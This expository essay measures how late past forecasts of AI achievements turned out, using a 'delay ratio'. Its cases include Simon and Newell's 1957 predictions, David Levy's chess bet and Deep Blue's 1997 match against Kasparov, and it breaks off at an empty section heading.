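# Timing errors in forecasts for AI problems that were eventually mastered

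## The 1957 forecasts and how a timing error is measured

A timing error in an AI forecast is the gap between the date a forecaster gave for an achievement and the date it happened. Researchers have made dated forecasts about artificial intelligence since the field began in the mid-1950s. Some of the achievements they forecast have still not happened. Others have, but not on the forecast date. Computers now beat the best human players of chess, checkers and Go, translate and transcribe speech, and prove new theorems. The timing error can be calculated when both dates are on record.

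In the best-known case, Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had turned to computing, and his collaborator Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took almost forty years. It is harder to say whether such a delay is typical of the problems AI eventually mastered, partly because people have scored even the 1957 forecasts in incompatible ways. A fair comparison needs one measure, applied by the same rules in every case.

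### The address of 14 November 1957

Simon gave the forecasts in a speech in Pittsburgh, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management and planning. The society's journal published the text early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The two men noted that Simon had given the speech but that its content was joint work.

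Their subject was the limits of operations research. Up to then it had dealt with well-structured problems, the kind that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is not like that. Simon and Newell argued that computers could now begin on the ill-structured remainder by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a result. They then made four predictions, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints with long extracts from the speech. Within ten years:

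- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most psychological theories would be written as computer programs, or else as "qualitative statements" about the features of such programs.

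The ten years ended on 14 November 1967. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of the field, had hoped in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that AI researchers would meet on the tenth anniversary "to measure their vision against reality".

Simon also made a larger claim in the speech, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker that reviewed early AI forecasts, read this as optimism about highly general AI within the next few decades. That may well be what Simon meant, but he gave no date, so nobody can measure how late the prediction is.

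The forecasts drew on the early programs available at the time, and Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors. At the University of Illinois, the ILLIAC computer was composing music, and a judge whom Simon considered competent had told him that the result was "aesthetically interesting".

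Newell and Simon's main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist. They had written it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, to find proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. As Laird and Rosenbloom explain in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the program treated proving as a search. Each state in the search was a theorem, and operators made new theorems by combining existing ones, modifying them or taking them apart. Many operators could apply at any state, so heuristics selected the ones to try. Simon worked through the procedure by hand on 15 December 1955. In a trial run, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted as one subroutine, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. A computer running the program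 produced its first proof on 9 August 1956.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems that its makers set it. It found a new and better proof of one of them, theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. This was a real achievement, but it fell far short of the important new theorem that had been forecast, since the theorems had been published decades earlier. Dreyfus noted that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. The theorems were apparently easier to prove than they had seemed from the Logic Theorist's 38 successes.

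Simon and Newell's ten-year figure was a judgement rather than an extrapolation in the strict sense. They cited recent developments and the speed of research, but they had no series of measurements to extend to a date.

The objections came quickly. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal in March 1958, and Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summed up the complaint: Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman's *Letter to the Editor* (1958) also offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": never make negative predictions. The joke has a serious side for anyone who keeps score. A prediction that something will happen, with no deadline, can never fail; it can only be early. Simon and Newell did at least supply a deadline. (Bellman himself made a ten-year forecast in 1965, about checkers.)

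### The delay ratio

Every dated forecast has a *forecast wait*, the years between the day the forecaster made it and the date it named. For each of the four predictions of 1957 that is ten years. The *actual wait* is the years between the same starting day and the day the achievement came. Dividing one by the other gives the *delay ratio*:

R = actual wait / forecast wait

A ratio of 1 means the achievement came on time. A ratio of 4 means it took four times as long as forecast, and 0.5 means it took half as long.

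Suppose that in January 2000 an engineer predicts that a robot will be able to fold any basket of laundry by January 2005, and such a robot arrives in January 2012. The forecast wait is five years and the actual wait is twelve, so the robot is seven years late and R = 12/5 = 2.4.

The delay ratio divides the full wait, including the years the forecast allowed, by the forecast time. If the engineer's five-year forecast comes true seven years late, the ratio is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. It is a mistake to divide only the seven years of lateness by five, which gives 1.4. The same mistake appears in the literature on the chess forecast. Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001) reports Simon's remark that 30 years instead of 10 is a rather small error factor, which suggests a factor of three. But the forecast was 30 years late, so the full wait was close to 40 years and the factor was close to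 four.

The starting date also matters a little. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to an internet mailing list, counted from the 1958 printed version and got 39 years for chess. Counting from the speech adds some months, which hardly changes the ratio for a ten-year forecast but would change it noticeably for a three-year one.

"Within ten years" sets a latest date, so the forecast would have been right if a computer had won the chess title in 1961, even though the delay ratio would have been about 0.4. Nobody knows which year Simon and Newell thought most likely, but it was presumably before the last one. Using the full ten years as the forecast wait is therefore the most lenient choice. If they privately expected seven years, a forty-year wait gives a ratio of 5.7 against that guess but only 4 against the deadline. For "within" forecasts, the delay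 ratio R is thus a lower bound on how badly the forecaster misjudged the time. To be equally lenient with a forecast of "three to five years", we divide the actual wait by five.

The ratio also needs a companion figure, the error in years. Write F for the forecast wait and E for the error, meaning the actual wait minus the forecast wait. Then

R = 1 + E/F

and for any given error the ratio grows as the forecast wait shrinks. An achievement that comes three years late has a ratio of 4 if the forecaster had allowed one year, 1.3 if the forecaster had allowed ten, and 1.1 for thirty. Conversely, a ratio of 4 can mean three years' lateness or ninety. Someone who expects a result next year and gets it in four has made a much smaller mistake, for most practical purposes, than someone who expects it in ten years and waits forty, and R by itself cannot separate them.

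### Why the finish line comes first

Measuring the actual wait requires an end date, so each forecast needs a *finish line*, the event that counts as showing that the problem has been mastered. A forecast whose finish line has been crossed is a *resolved forecast*, and only resolved forecasts have a delay ratio.

In *Omni Interview*, published in the magazine *Omni* in June 1994, Stewart asked Simon about the rosy forecasts of AI researchers. Simon went through his four predictions and said that all except the chess prediction had come true within the ten years. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), by a blogger on defence management, concluded that only the chess prediction had come true at all. In both assessments chess missed its deadline, but they differ on almost everything else. In a 1998 e-mail exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your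 prediction about chess*, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again.

The music forecast shows how such a disagreement arises. In 1957 the forecast was for music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. When Simon restated it for Stewart, he described it as music "of aesthetic interest". His evidence was the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had generated on the Illinois computer, and the later *Computer Cantata*. He had played recordings of both to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and they found the music aesthetically interesting. He told Stewart, "I didn't say it had to be great music, so that passed my test."

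This has two problems. First, the original forecast specified critics, whereas Simon chose a few musicians and asked them his own question. Second, ILLIAC was already composing in 1957, and Simon had told his audience so and reported the same compliment in nearly the same words. If the *Illiac Suite* fulfills the forecast, it did so before Simon made it.

Other candidates are no harder to find. In November 1997, Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, passed on a suggestion from Anders Sandberg, another member of the mailing list, that the composer David Cope's program EMI might qualify. Sandberg thought it could fool at least some listeners in a musical version of the Turing test, while describing it as probably closer to computer-assisted composition. Services such as Suno now turn a line of text into a finished song with vocals, and in November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an act made with AI, reached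 the top of *Billboard*'s chart of country download sales. Buyers, though, are not critics, and a person usually writes the prompt and picks the result. Measured from the speech, the candidates give these ratios:

| Candidate finish line for the music forecast | Date | Actual wait | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Illiac Suite* | before the speech | none | 0 |
| *Computer Cantata* | 1963 | about 6 years | about 0.6 |
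| Sandberg's suggestion of EMI | 1997 | 40 years | 4.0 |
| AI song at the top of a *Billboard* sales chart | 2025 | 68 years | 6.8 |

A writer could pick the top row of the table to argue that Simon was too cautious, or pick EMI to argue for a delay of four. A strict reader could reject every row and call the forecast unresolved. The phrase "accepted by critics" doesn't specify how many critics must accept the piece, or whether they may know that a machine wrote it.

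The psychology forecast has a similar problem with the word "most". Simon and Newell's own work was quite definite about the kind of theory they meant. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how a person would perform on specified tasks and to state which processes and mechanisms produced that performance. A running program does both. But the forecast gave no way to count how many of psychology's theories had taken the form of a program.

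By the deadline, few psychological theories had taken the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which could be expected to be receptive to the approach, and found that it was running no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. Its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–1966, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department at Carnegie, most of the younger psychologists he and Newell tried to recruit stayed with behaviourism. The view of the mind as a kind of computer spread widely only after personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s.

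If that spread counts as fulfilling the forecast, the ratio is a little over 2. But a widely shared picture of the mind is a looser standard than a majority of theories written as programs. It might satisfy the second half of the forecast, about "qualitative statements", since a textbook that describes memory as storage and retrieval arguably describes the characteristics of programs. In 1994 Simon dismissed the difficulty and counted the forecast as met. He allowed that one could quibble about "most", but pointed to the acceptance of his and Newell's General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist.

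Later events don't make the forecast easier to score. Ohlsson (2012) writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades, then declined from the early 1990s. Gobet reports that Simon, in old age, was disappointed to see connectionism and then neuroscience overtaking his kind of psychology. But connectionism models the mind with networks of simple connected units, and these models are also computer programs, so psychology could have moved towards Simon's forecast even as his school declined. Computational models have kept spreading, though much of psychology still states its theories in ordinary prose. Sullivan's 1997 judgement that the psychology forecast was "not easy to assess" is still fair.

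The remedy is to decide which event would fulfil the forecast before calculating anything, using the forecaster's original wording. If that wording doesn't identify an event that both sides of the argument could date, the forecast gets no ratio. This rule excludes the music and psychology forecasts. It keeps the chess forecast, because there is a recognised world champion and a dated match in which that champion lost. The theorem forecast is a borderline case, because a proof has a date but whether a theorem is "important" is a matter of opinion.

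### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the road

Critics of early AI objected to the reasoning behind its forecasts even more than to their timing. The *first-step fallacy* is the inference that more of the same work will turn an early success into full mastery. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, and compares the mistake to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats a better-known comparison from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave a nearly pure example in 1958 when they wrote, as Dreyfus quotes them, that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving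 power that the theorem and music forecasts needed.

The fallacy is most serious when a goal may be unreachable, and nobody can rule that out for a goal that has not yet been met. When machines eventually mastered a problem, the goal was reachable and the forecaster was wrong only about the date. Forecasts about such problems can therefore show how far informed people misjudge the timing of an attainable goal. They cannot show that AI's remaining goals are reachable, and critics cannot cite them as examples of unreachable goals.

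A forecaster can be right that a problem will be solved but wrong about the method. Simon expected chess programs to win by using the heuristics of human experts, but IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 through speed of calculation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote that Simon "had predicted the win, not the route towards it." A delay can thus include years spent on a method that never solved the problem, as well as slow progress on the one that did.

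A common claim is that the problems AI mastered took three to four times as long as forecasters expected, which means the delay ratio R should mostly be between 3 and 4 for resolved forecasts. Much of the claim's appeal comes from chess and from Simon, who told Stewart in 1994 that he had been "off by a factor of four". No computer had yet beaten the world champion, so this factor was itself a forecast, and it turned out to be a good one. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a reference entry, repeats the factor but misstates the prediction as one about beating a grandmaster, which is easier than winning the world title. One forecast cannot establish what is usual. If the claim holds, forecasts by other people, about other problems and over shorter and longer waits, should give similar ratios. Ratios clustered near 1 would count against it as much as ratios clustered near 10.

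## Chess forecasts of 1957 and 1968

On 14 November 1957, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion in ten years. IBM's Deep Blue completed its victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, 39.5 years after the forecast. The error is 29.5 years and the delay ratio is 3.95.

These figures use the 1997 match as the end point, which is open to dispute. The forecast was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion", and Deep Blue never held the title. Sullivan, who thought the forecast had arguably come true in 1997, conceded that no major chess organisation recognised the match as a championship. Crocker (1997), replying on the same mailing list, wanted to wait another few years. He argued that IBM's team had designed the machine specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have gone out in the preliminary rounds that a human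 challenger must survive.

The result was also close. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, give the score as 3½–2½. Chess organisations measure playing strength with the Elo rating, a number that they calculate from a player's results. A player rated x points above an opponent should score this share of the points:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a rating gap of 200 points gives the stronger side an expected score of just under 76%. Deep Blue's 58% score against Kasparov corresponds to a gap of about 58 points, and six games are far too few to establish such a small difference. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, thought Kasparov was poorly prepared.

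Even so, the match is a reasonable finish line. Simon and Newell added the words "unless the rules bar it from competition", which suggests that they cared about playing strength and foresaw that officials might refuse to let a machine enter. Simon told Stewart plainly that he had been wrong about chess. He never used the clause as an excuse, though it could be read as cancelling the forecast if the rules exclude computers. A stricter finish line would not change the ratio much either, because each extra year adds only 0.1. Seirawan wrote that the human's defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007, and the later date would make R 4.95.

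### The bet with David Levy

In August 1968, nine months after the 1957 forecast passed its deadline, John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar forecast. He had lost a friendly game to David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, at a party during an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that within ten years there would be a program that could beat Levy. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was earning £895 a year, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Levy and Newborn (1982) tell the story in *The Levy Bet*.

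Accounts differ on who bet against Levy. Regan names "Alan Newell", which would mean that Simon's co-author was wrong about chess twice. But Levy named McCarthy and Michie in 1982 and again in the oral history, recorded in 2005. A letter he published in February 1979, reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, lists four opponents: McCarthy, Michie, Seymour Papert of MIT, and Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called COKO. The 1968 forecast therefore came from different people than the 1957 one, so it is separate evidence of how AI researchers judged chess.

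The bet grew in stages, according to the Computer History Museum interview. Papert joined at what Levy thought was the following year's workshop. He first offered to bet on five years rather than ten, but Levy said this would be unfair to Papert, who then took £250 on the longer term. Kozdrowicki added another £250 in about 1971. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. Nobody wrote any of this down. Levy and McCarthy had shaken hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978.

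For most of the decade the researchers had no program to play against Levy. In a remark quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he wrote that until 1977 there seemed to be no point in a formal match. He played one in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. The program calculated short sequences of moves well but could not calculate very far ahead, so Levy checked each position for tricks up to about seven moves long and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later.

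Levy overdid his quiet approach in the first game and was lucky to draw, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and the program "just killed" him. He returned to his quiet approach, won the fifth game and took the match 3½–1½.

That fourth game makes the forecast hard to score. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy had forecast a program that could beat Levy, and one did so in a serious game almost exactly ten years later. If one game was enough, R is 1 and the forecast was on time. But McCarthy, Michie and Papert all paid up, though they would have gained from that reading, so they evidently understood the bet to be about a match.

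Levy lost a match to Carnegie Mellon University's chess machine Deep Thought in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. He lost all four games, as he had predicted. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years. The actual wait was 21.3 years, so R is about 2.1.

Levy's lack of practice does not undermine the result, since he judged Deep Thought stronger than he had been at his best. The date could be a little late, though, because a machine may have reached his level before anyone arranged a match. After he beat Cray Blitz in 1984, a standing prize of $5,000 attracted no serious challenger until Deep Thought's team. Thompson (1990), who had built the chess machine Belle, recalled that only the best computers played at master level in the early 1980s, but by 1990 shops sold machines that did. If a program could have beaten Levy in the summer of 1987,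 R would be 1.9.

The later stakes give further ratios. In 1979, Levy also made a new five-year bet of $1,000 with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. Most of the starting dates below come from Levy's memory, so the ratios are approximate.

| Forecast that a program would beat Levy | Made | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Michie | August 1968 | 10 | 21.3 | 2.1 |
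| Papert, five-year offer that Levy declined | about 1969 | 5 | about 20 | 4.1 |
| Papert, share of the main bet | about 1969 | about 9 | about 20 | 2.3 |
| Kozdrowicki | about 1971 | about 7 | about 18 | 2.6 |
| Michie, doubling his stake | about 1974 | about 4 | about 15 | 3.8 |
| McCracken | 1979 | 5 | about 11 | 2.2 |

The forecasters in the main bet all missed the same deadline by 11.3 years, but their ratios range from 2.1 to 3.8 because they made their forecasts at different times. Michie's ratio rose when he bet on the same date again with less time left.

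Accepting a bet is also a weaker claim than predicting that something will happen "within ten years", because someone who accepts even odds needs only to think the event more likely than not. McCarthy told Levy that he was sure, but the others may have thought only that the odds were favourable, or bet for fun.

The 1968 forecast has a much lower ratio than Simon and Newell's, partly because Levy was an easier opponent than the world champion. He put his own international rating in 1978 at 2,360 to 2,370, whereas Kasparov became the first player to pass 2,800. By the Elo formula, a player of Levy's strength would score about 8% of the points against one rated 2,800. But the later starting date matters more. If Simon and Newell had forecast only a victory over a player like Levy, the wait would have been 32 years and their ratio 3.2. If McCarthy and Michie had forecast a victory over the world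 champion by 1978, which Levy's accounts do not say they did, their ratio would have been 2.9.

### Selective search and fast search

Simon expected a computer to win by choosing which positions to examine, as people do. He explained to Stewart that with about 20 possible moves in a position, 20 replies to each and 20 answers to each reply, a player already faces 8,000 positions, far more than anyone can examine. Grandmasters seldom consider more than 100, because they recognise familiar patterns and so know where to look. If programmers could turn that skill into rules, even a slow machine might play very well. On this view, the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge about human thinking, which Simon and Newell were already studying, so ten years may have seemed enough.

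Their own chess program, written with Cliff Shaw, followed this approach and played badly. A ten-year-old beat it, though Simon told Stewart the child was "a pretty bright one". In the 1960s he and the psychologist George Baylor did better with MATER, a program that found many celebrated checkmating combinations while looking at no more than 100 choices. But MATER handled only attacks on the king, where, unlike in most chess positions, a few heuristics such as continuing to give check sharply reduce the options.

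Selective programs also risk discarding the best move, or missing the reply that refutes their plan, because they reject some moves without examining them. Tony Marsland's short history of computer chess, in the book for which Thompson wrote the preface, gives the example of Blitz, the forerunner of Cray Blitz. Blitz used a quick evaluation to drop some moves from every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its programmers gave up the practice when they got a faster computer. Marsland thought Belle's win in the 1980 computer championship was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could more than make up for missing knowledge, an idea AI researchers had been slow to accept.

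Wide searches became practical partly because of alpha-beta, a method that saves work without guessing. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move lets the opponent win a knight, it can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. If each position has m legal moves and the program looks d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side), a full search examines m^d final positions. Regan explains that alpha-beta needs to examine only about m^(d/2) if it tries the best moves first. For 30 moves and four plies, the number falls from 810,000 to about 900.

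In 1957, Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM, and his colleagues wrote what the Chessprogramming wiki's *The Bernstein Chess Program* calls the first complete chess program. It considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, which makes 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions. At its best, alpha-beta could have searched to the same depth with fewer final positions, without ruling out any move by guesswork. The wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes McCarthy's remark that Bernstein and other early chess programmers had not noticed the method. The same page also lists Newell and Simon among the method's independent inventors, so they had helped to create a tool that made the rival approach work.

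McCarthy had made the same assumption about method in his losing bet with Levy. When he sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing, according to the Computer History Museum interview. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force, in which programs examine huge numbers of positions fairly unintelligently.

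Deep Blue combined speed with considerable chess knowledge, and people disagreed at once about which mattered more. In separate halves of a joint article, Seirawan credited brute calculation, while Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued for knowledge. Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its 1996 match with Kasparov. Each extra ply multiplied the work by perhaps four or five, so the doubling let it search only a fraction of a ply deeper. Yet the grandmasters who watched in 1997 all commented on a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata attributed the change to a large store of opening moves, better judgement of the positions at the end of each search, and an ability to recognise different kinds of position and weigh their features accordingly.

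This is a good argument about one year's improvement, but it explains little of the progress in the previous four decades. Deep Blue's knowledge may explain why it beat Kasparov in 1997 after losing to him in 1996, but it became good enough to play him because of its speed. Simon was also hardly neutral, since he had argued for forty years that knowledge beats search.

### Twenty-five doublings

Bernstein's program, running on an IBM 704, took about eight minutes to examine 2,401 positions and choose a move, or about five positions a second. Seirawan's figure for Deep Blue is about 200 million a second. That is about 40 million times as fast, or a little over 25 doublings in speed.

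Twenty-five doublings over 39.5 years is one every 19 months, which is close to the ordinary pace of progress in computer hardware over the period. Speed would have had to double every five months to reach the same level in ten years. The result barely depends on the exact inputs. Simon and Munakata's figure for Deep Blue, 18 billion positions in three minutes, is 100 million a second. Using this figure removes one doubling and lengthens the doubling time from 19 months to between 19 and 20.

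At the actual pace, a machine of November 1967 would have examined about 420 positions a second. Deep Blue was nearly half a million times faster, so the earlier machine could have played as well only by choosing better positions to examine. If raw speed was the only way to win, the ten-year date could not have been met, and steady hardware progress would roughly account for a delay ratio close to 4.

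Human champions, however, play at the highest level without raw speed. Simon and Munakata estimated that a strong player almost never examines more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move. Over three minutes, that is about six a second, roughly the speed of Bernstein's program. A 1957 machine was therefore fast enough in positions per second, if someone could have told it which positions to examine and how to judge them. But a count of positions leaves out the large amount of computation needed to recognise patterns.

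The speed of 200 million positions a second is also only that of the machine IBM built. A slower machine with better chess knowledge might have beaten Kasparov earlier, and nobody has shown that 25 doublings were the minimum. The arithmetic therefore explains when IBM's machine won, but it doesn't establish that every route to a computer champion had to take forty years.

### Simon's defence and Berliner's objection

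Simon never withdrew the forecast. In his 1998 exchange with Rapaport, he said he would make all four predictions again "for the same reasons". Gobet reports that Simon was pleased with the 1997 result, which he saw as a vindication, but disappointed by the brute-force method.

Whether a factor of three or four is a small error, as Simon thought, depends on what the forecast is for. Simon was right, despite the long delay, that computers could reach the top of a game many people considered a test of intellect. But the forecast was a poor guide to when this would happen. A 1957 forecast that a computer champion would take 160 years would have been wrong by the same factor of four in the other direction, and few people would now call it a success.

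Simon explained the delay by telling Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, "and there wasn't". IBM's later success gives this some support. IBM began its development programme in late 1989, attracted by the recognition that would come from beating the champion, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Kasparov lost about seven and a half years later. But IBM had Deep Thought's example and the chips of the 1990s, while the same effort in 1960 would have had a machine that examined a few positions a second. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, recalls in her memoir chapter *Herbert Simon* that he explained his four predictions to her "not entirely convincingly".

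Hans Berliner, a chess master who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought the date was unscientific from the start. In a tribute that the Chessprogramming wiki reprints, he recalled reading about Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and laughing at the forecast. He saw nothing in the program that resembled master play. It had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses in the games it had played. Berliner was writing after Simon's death in 2001, when the outcome was known, and he misdated the speech to 1956, but he described the evidence accurately. Simon had told his own audience that the chess programs of the day handled only the rudiments of the game, and as late as 1968 Levy easily beat a well-known program that MIT students had written.

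Whenever Berliner raised the matter, Simon answered that such predictions motivate a field to pursue important goals, and he would point to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. But he also complained to Stewart that the effort in computer chess never came, so if the forecast was meant to draw people into the field, it largely failed. The comparison with Leonardo does not justify the date, which Berliner found indefensible. Leonardo is not known to have set a date for human flight, and a goal can inspire people without one.

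Berliner conceded that without people like Simon, probably nobody would have tried to build a program that played in the human style. He thought these programs failed because programmers had to adjust their knowledge by hand, and no one could keep track of all the adjustments. Until programs could learn for themselves, he wrote, there was "really no hope" of success by that route. He pointed to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which became a top player by playing millions of games against itself. If Berliner was right, the 1957 forecast depended on a learning method that Simon and Newell did not have, as well as on rules of thumb that they expected to find.

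## Chess forecasts made between 1973 and 1996

AI researchers made the forecasts of 1957 and 1968, and the dates they named were too early. Over the next three decades, chess masters, rival programmers and the builders of the machines also made forecasts, and many of them expected progress to be slower than it was. This section measures all forecasts of a computer champion against Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov on 11 May 1997. If a forecaster named only a calendar year, the forecast wait ends in the middle of that year.

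Chess players had long been sceptical. In *Chess and Computers*, the chess historian Winter reprints a report of a 1963 Moscow television discussion about whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. The former champion Vasily Smyslov held that a machine could not play better than a man. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years a machine could compete with masters and even grandmasters. Even Averbakh's forecast was too cautious, since a machine beat a leading grandmaster in 1988, after 25 years.

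In 1973, halfway through his ten-year bet that no program would beat him, David Levy said that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book" (reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*). He gave no date, so this forecast has no delay ratio (R). But Levy also speculated that no program would gain the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, a forecast wait of at least 27 years. The international chess federation did not give titles to machines, but by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters. If the forecast is judged by playing strength instead of title, R is at most about 0.6.

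By 1979 Levy was "absolutely sure" that a computer would become champion in due course. He told the magazine *Omni* that programs had first impressed him in 1974, while he was commentating at a tournament in Stockholm. An American program gave up a piece for a better position just after he had told the audience that he would be very surprised if it did. He also expected computers to be a hundred thousand or even a million times faster within a decade. This forecast was much too high, at least for chess. The best programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second, according to *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a 1989 New Zealand newspaper column by Rocks. Deep Thought examined 750,000 in 1988, less than 200 times as many.

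### Extrapolating the ratings

Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, extrapolated the trend in chess programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 to the level of the world champion. This was more systematic than the forecasts of 1957 and 1968, which were not extrapolations.

The calculation needs the best program's current rating, the champion's rating as a target, and the number of points that programs gain each year. Then

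date = current year + (champion's rating − program's rating) / points gained per year

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by Deep Thought's designers, reports that Northwestern University's program passed a rating of 2,000 in 1979 and Bell Laboratories' machine Belle passed 2,200 in 1983. Deep Thought had reached 2,552 by the summer of 1990. Programs therefore gained about 50 points a year in both periods. The article's figures imply that Kasparov's record rating was about 2,900, presumably on the American scale that the designers used for their own machine. At 50 points a year, programs would close the 348-point gap in about seven years and reach Kasparov's record in 1997.

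That accuracy is partly luck. If the target is 2,800, which is closer to Kasparov's international rating, the line reaches it in 1995. Deep Thought also performed better after August 1988 than its official rating, with results above 2,600. A line from 2,000 in 1979 through 2,600 in 1988 reaches 2,900 in about 1993. Reasonable inputs give any date from 1993 to 1997, which is still a narrow range compared with people's guesses at the time.

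Sources disagree about the year Levy himself projected. In a chess newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley summarised Levy and Monty Newborn's 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess* and gave the year as 1994. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* (2016), Levy recalled that his article had predicted 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion.

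Both dates could be genuine if the trend reached the champion's level in 1994 and Levy allowed a few more years for a match. But 1994 is the safer figure for the graph, because Whitley wrote four years before Deep Blue won, when nobody had a reason to prefer 1997. Using 1994 gives R = 10.9/8, or about 1.4, while 1997 would give 1.0. At 50 rating points a year, the difference between the dates amounts to only 150 points.

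Deep Thought's designers made a different extrapolation, from the speed of the machine. In the 1970s programmers had found that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. Even with alpha-beta, each ply multiplied the number of positions by about six. A machine that is k times as fast can therefore search log k / log 6 plies deeper, and

points gained = 200 × log k / log 6

Doubling the speed adds about 77 points by this rule, and a thousandfold increase adds about 770. The designers were planning a machine at least 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, able to examine a billion positions a second. They added about 800 points to Deep Thought's rating of 2,600 and got 3,400, which was 500 above Kasparov's record. They believed that with other improvements the machine would beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". R is 3.8 if the forecast is taken to mean the middle of 1992. This exaggerates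 their error, because "as soon as" suggests that 1992 was the earliest date they thought realistic.

The hardware took longer than the team planned. The 1990 design called for 1,000 chess chips, but the machine that played in Copenhagen in February 1993 had 14. One reason, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, was that IBM had hired the team with a lot of publicity and needed results quickly, whereas at Carnegie Mellon they could have spent years on a redesign (quoted in Müller and Schaeffer, *Man Versus Machine*, 2018).

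Speed also added less to playing strength than the rule implied. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought, or about eight doublings. At 77 points per doubling, the rating would have risen from Deep Thought's 2,600 to about 3,220. A player that strong should score 86% against one rated 2,900, but Deep Blue scored 58%. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, also started from Deep Thought but assumed that a doubling added only about 40 points above a rating of 2,500. Eight doublings at that rate give about 2,920, which fits the close match much better. Even 40 points may be too high, since Deep Blue also had more chess knowledge than Deep Thought.

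Robinson estimated that a machine rated near 3,000 was possible by 1995, but did not predict that it would beat the champion. He expected its style to be very unbalanced and thought the best grandmasters might still defeat it with deep positional play. He also warned against the overconfidence that had led computer scientists to lose bets to Levy.

### Berliner and Kasparov

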